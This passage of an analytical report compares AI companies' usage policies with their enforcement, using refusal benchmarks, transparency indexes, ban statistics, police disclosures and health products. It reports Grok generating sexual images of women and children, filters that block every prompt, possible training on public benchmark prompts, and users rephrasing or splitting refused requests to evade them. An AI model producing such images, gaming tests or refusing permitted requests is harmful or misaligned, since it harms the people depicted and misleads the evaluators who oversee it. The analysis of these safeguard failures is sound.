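Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at 89%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest outside the Claude models. Databricks's DBRX Instruct had the lowest, at 15%. Databricks had published a usage policy for DBRX, with at least two clauses that match BigCode's, but the model helped with most of the risky requests. The policy may not have covered some of the risks those requests involved.

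The researchers also compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their developers' policies. The Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of the 31 categories that Anthropic's policy covered, but fewer than 70% of requests for automated decisions and fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine. OpenAI's models refused less overall, with gaps on the same two subjects and on fraud, political persuasion and harm to children.

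The low scores on advice are weak evidence that either company ignored its policy. Both policies allowed professional advice if a qualified person reviewed it, and a model can't detect whether anyone will. The bank in the example might have a loan officer check every recommendation. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the entire system. Fraud is a better test because a phishing email would be unacceptable even if someone reviewed it.

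Refusals can also change while a policy stays much the same. Over four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average refusal rate in the categories that OpenAI's policy covered fell from above 60% to below 40%. OpenAI may have relaxed its safeguards, or it may have been correcting refusals of harmless requests. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains only risky prompts, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

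Zeng and colleagues connect the newer versions' refusal rate of below 10% for military requests with OpenAI's removal of its military ban in January 2024. But one of those versions, 1106, is named for 6 November 2023, two months before the policy changed. OpenAI may have changed the model in anticipation, or the two changes may be unrelated.

### What newer tests show

Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote all the old prompts and added 21 risks from recent regulations, including theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. It tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The score is the average grade, with half marks for evasive answers.

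GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A company can enforce a policy this way, but a filter that always blocked credit decisions along with malware would be of little use to the banks and hospitals these companies want as customers. The filters may have reacted to a stream of suspicious requests from one account, in which case an ordinary user might get different treatment.

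The other 12 models scored from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Several did much worse on the new English prompts than on the 2024 ones, even with the same grader. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. The new prompts may be more convincing, but developers could also have trained their models on the old ones, which are public.

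A written rule is a poor guide to what a model will refuse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, the comparison of five companies' terms in November 2025, found that Google had rules on misinformation, elections, sexually explicit content, and harmful content such as bullying and self-harm, and that xAI had none of these. Yet xAI's Grok 4.3 scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of these subjects.

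| Subject in AIR-BENCH Live | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Influencing politics | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Deterring people from democratic participation | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Political persuasion | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Harassment | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Adult content | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Erotic content | 0.16 | 0.03 |

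Grok 4.3 is the newer model, which may explain part of the difference, and xAI may have changed its terms since November 2025. The test also used only two prompts per risk in each of four languages, so the score for a subject with one risk depends on just eight answers. Even so, the gap on misinformation is too large to fit the idea that companies write a rule and then train their models to follow it.

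These tests have a common weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the 2024 benchmark examines models in isolation, with one message and one reply. A real fraudster who is refused can rephrase the request or split it into innocent-looking parts, so the benchmark may overstate how well a model resists determined users.

A fairer test of a policy would also include harmless requests. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses 1,974 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. However, it compares models with rules they generate, not with company policies. Developers could run such tests on their own policies, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that they rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks for their frontier models.

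### Accounts that companies ban

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly 8,000 a day, so automated systems probably handle most of the bans. The number is good evidence that Anthropic enforces at least some of its rules.

The total doesn't show which rules Anthropic enforces, because the company can also ban people for breaching its terms of service or its policy on supported regions. Someone who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country may count the same as someone who uses it to write malware. The total also doesn't show how much abuse Anthropic misses. The company's analysis of 250,000 conversations before the American midterms is more useful for that, because it gives violations of the election rules as a share of all use.

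Few such rates exist for other kinds of misuse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations' public documents. It judged the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations to be moderate and the others' limited. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. The law is a likely reason for the difference, because American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and no such general duty covers romance scams or fake reviews.

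Companies sometimes go further than banning a user and call the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but didn't notify the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

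In the second case, OpenAI did enforce its rules by finding and suspending the account. It may not have had enough information to foresee the attack, and a report to the police might not have prevented it. But a suspension only stops someone from using the product, which helps little if the danger is outside it. The case is closer to means–ends decoupling than to a policy that nobody enforces.

It is also hard to say whether Anthropic and OpenAI were applying different standards. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American companies and found that none disclosed which specific facts lead to a police report or whether users would be told about it afterwards. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a published threshold would tell dangerous users how to stay below it. But it also means that people who confide violent thoughts cannot know when the company might report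 them to the police.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 points for the information they make available. Five of those points are for disclosing who may use the model, what they may do with it, how the company enforces its usage policy, enforcement statistics, and differences between regions.

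| Points for usage policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anthropic |
| 4 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| 3 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| 2 | Meta |

Every company disclosed who may use its model and for what. Meta's two points must therefore be for these disclosures, so it earned none for enforcement. Together, the 13 companies earned all 26 points available for stating the rules, but only 19 of the 39 available for enforcement and regional differences.

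In the 2023 index, only three of ten companies disclosed how they enforced their policies. The 2025 edition dropped the earlier points on justifications and appeals, and added enforcement statistics and regional differences. The two editions therefore can't show whether companies became more open about enforcement.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also scored zero on seven points about monitoring after release. These cover reports of misuse, security incidents, user feedback and protection for outside researchers. The index's researchers had a Chinese speaker search for documents from the two Chinese companies, but warn that relevant information may still have been harder to find. They add that Chinese companies may answer to their government in ways the index doesn't recognise.

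The index leaves out many other developers. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Stability AI didn't respond. None of the eight developers from smaller markets discussed earlier, such as TII and Sarvam AI, was among the 13. A few of them may publish something about enforcement on their websites, but nobody has scored it in a way that allows comparison with Anthropic or Google.

A low score doesn't prove that a company neglects enforcement, since it may have a large abuse team and not disclose it. OpenAI and DeepSeek earned the same three points for their usage policies, but one could have ten times as many people reviewing abuse as the other and their scores would still be equal. Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher overall.

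The White House commitments of 2023 offer another comparison between published rules and the means to enforce them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. All except Apple had reported inappropriate uses of their models. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller American developer, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who handle abuse.

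To earn the point for a trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Publishing a list of forbidden uses requires far less. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, but missed this point. The average score was 53%, and Apple had the lowest, 13%.

The study relied on what companies chose to publish. Some items were difficult to score, and the two researchers who scored every item separately initially agreed on 76% of them. They gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against that step. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

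### Why downloaded models are hard to police

Developers who release model weights can't produce most of the evidence described above, because they don't see what people do with the downloaded copies. Partnership on AI found that practical difficulties with guidance on reporting the effects of open models reduce how much developers report.

McDuff and colleagues argue that tools for tracking whether people obey model licences are "severely lacking". A code scanner might find that a company's software includes a restricted model, but it can't easily show whether the company uses the model to answer customers or to deceive them. Large organisations may have the resources to investigate, but a university group that releases a model usually doesn't.

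The researchers suggest public sites for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. These would solve only part of the problem, because even if a watermark linked a scam message to a particular model, the developer would still have to find out who had run it and persuade a court to enforce the licence. Some developers may instead try to weaken a model's abilities in certain areas before releasing it. This approach doesn't depend on catching anyone, but it could make the model worse for legitimate users.

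A downloaded model could still refuse harmful requests, though users with enough skill can train it to stop. Some models have no such protection to remove. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images and found no sign of working safety filters in any of the open-source ones, which neither refused unsafe requests nor returned errors. The commercial models did both to varying degrees. The licence may be the only restriction on how people use open-source models like these.

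### Grok's images of women and children

In late December 2025, Grok users uploaded photos of women and asked the chatbot to undress them. Others used it to make sexual images of children. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* reports at least 20,000 such images from 25 December onwards. Grok sometimes showed a woman in a small bikini rather than naked, which suggests that xAI had some limit on nudity but not on sexualising people without their consent.

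The paper, dated 12 January 2026, also estimates that, in theory, Grok produced one such image every few seconds. But 20,000 images over those 18 days would average only about one every 78 seconds. If the faster rate lasted for more than a day or two, the total was much higher than 20,000.

xAI's terms of November 2025 had rules on child safety, illegal activity and privacy, although the paper credits them with no general rule on sexually explicit content. The images of children clearly broke those terms. Undressing a woman in a photo without her consent very probably did too.

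xAI said it would suspend users who made such images. The European Commission declared the images illegal. But the paper's assessment in January was that little had been done to stop them and that the safeguards were failing.

Suspending users treats the problem as user misconduct, which is only partly right, because xAI also ran the model that made every image and could have blocked the requests. Whether a credit decision is acceptable may depend on what the bank does next, but a request to undress someone in a photo is suspicious from the start. xAI couldn't know whether the person in the photo had agreed, but it could have refused all such requests with little loss to legitimate users, so the difficulty of detecting violations is a weak excuse in this case.

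Readers of the transparency index, published in December 2025, had little warning. xAI scored as many points for its usage policy as OpenAI. Its zero for monitoring after release was a better indication, but three other companies also scored zero. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its ranking, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and gave it a failing grade.

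By then xAI had a newer model, Grok 4.3, which refused every request for non-consensual nudity in *AIR-BENCH Live*. It scored 0.50 on child sexual abuse, the lowest score of the 14 models. *AIR-BENCH Live* describes written prompts, not uploaded photos, so neither score shows whether xAI had fixed its image tools.

### Health products and health clauses

OpenAI warns users in its service terms that its products aren't meant for diagnosing or treating health problems. On 7 January 2026, it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* describes the product as somewhat at odds with that clause.

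A chatbot can follow a policy against diagnosis and still explain what a blood test measures or help someone prepare questions for a doctor. But such a policy is hard to follow. Someone who describes chest pain and asks whether it is serious wants something very close to a diagnosis, and a useful answer may have to include one.

The clause also restricts OpenAI less than it appears to. It describes what the services are for and makes users responsible for following health law, so its main effect is probably to limit OpenAI's liability. OpenAI's usage policy does require a licensed professional to be involved in tailored medical advice, but that policy binds OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI itself. A startup that sold a similar health chatbot using OpenAI's models would have to follow it.

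Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases, the same month. It promoted the product for coordinating patients' care, running clinical trials and reviewing prior authorisations, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to approve a treatment. Anthropic's usage policy classed health care as high-risk and required a person to review the output and the customer to disclose the use of AI.

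This is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which allowed health care uses under certain conditions. An insurer complies if a qualified person checks Claude's recommendations and the insurer tells patients about the AI. It is harder to know how carefully that person checks. A reviewer who handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and may satisfy the wording of the policy without catching many mistakes.

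Anthropic introduced its exception to human review, for decisions wholly in a person's favour, ten months after the launch, so its health business may have influenced the policy as well as having to follow it. That isn't necessarily bad, since a company learns from its products which rules are impractical. But a company can make a product and a policy consistent by changing either one.

xAI could not have defended Grok's images in the same way. A doctor's review can make medical advice safer, but no reviewer could make a sexual image of a child acceptable.

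### Whether companies with borrowed text do worse

Seven companies have policies with fairly clear origins, which allows a rough comparison between those that borrowed their policies and those that wrote their own. AIR-Bench, the transparency index and the White House study weren't designed for this comparison.

| Company | Main origin of its policy text | Index points for usage policy, out of 5 | AIR-BENCH Live score |
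|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly its own | 5 | 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Google | Mostly its own | 4 | 0.60 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| OpenAI | Mostly its own | 3 | 0.57 (GPT-4o) |
| Meta | Mostly its own | 2 | 0.64 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Writer | Partly OpenAI and the EU AI Act | 4 | Not tested |
| Alibaba | Largely American companies and Chinese rules | 3 | 0.60 (Qwen3-235B) |
| DeepSeek | Largely OpenAI and Chinese rules | 3 | 0.52 (DeepSeek V3.2) |

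The companies that mostly wrote their own policies average 3.5 points for disclosure, and those that borrowed theirs average 3.3. On refusals, the averages are 0.68 and 0.56, but most of that gap comes from Anthropic. Without Anthropic, the first group averages 0.60. The table leaves out the two perfect scores because they came from filters.

A sample of seven companies is too small to settle the question, and individual cases conflict. DBRX, whose policy contains borrowed clauses, had the lowest refusal rate in 2024. Writer also borrowed text, but it disclosed more about its usage policy than OpenAI or Meta did. Other companies copied Meta's policy, and Meta earned the fewest points of the 13. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Klyman co-wrote AIR-Bench, the transparency index and the White House study.

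Even a large gap might reflect company size rather than copying, since larger companies can more easily afford to write their own policies and enforce them. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Wang and colleagues also note that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Early signatories may have been more committed, or their existing practices may have fitted the commitments better. Companies that publish usage policies early could differ from later ones in the same way, which could distort the comparison because early policies are also more likely to be original.

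A better study would compare clauses within each company. Researchers could mark each clause as borrowed or original, excluding wording required by law or a supplier's contract. They could then write several prompts that break each clause and several similar but harmless ones, and record which prompts the company's service blocks. Because both kinds of clause come from the same company, its size and budget would affect both equally.

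Suppose 30 companies each had ten borrowed clauses and ten original ones, and refusal rates varied between clauses with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The difference between the average refusal rates for borrowed and original clauses would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points, but could easily produce one of 3 points.

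Companies tend to borrow bans on familiar problems such as harassment and write their own for risks peculiar to their products. If models refuse requests for harassment more reliably than requests that pose those other risks, borrowed clauses will look better enforced than they are. The researchers would therefore also need to compare clauses on the same subject, such as harassment clauses that some companies copied and others wrote themselves.

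They would also have to treat startups separately. If JetBrains' assistant refuses to write malware, the refusal may come from OpenAI's training or filters, so it is weak evidence that JetBrains enforces its own policy. A fairer test would be whether a startup acts on repeated violations by one of its own users.

Most of this testing would involve sending requests that the policies forbid, so the researchers would need the companies' permission or risk losing their accounts. Companies that expect to do well are more likely to agree. Comparing clauses within each company that agreed would still show whether it enforces borrowed clauses less than clauses it wrote itself, but the answer might differ at companies that refused.
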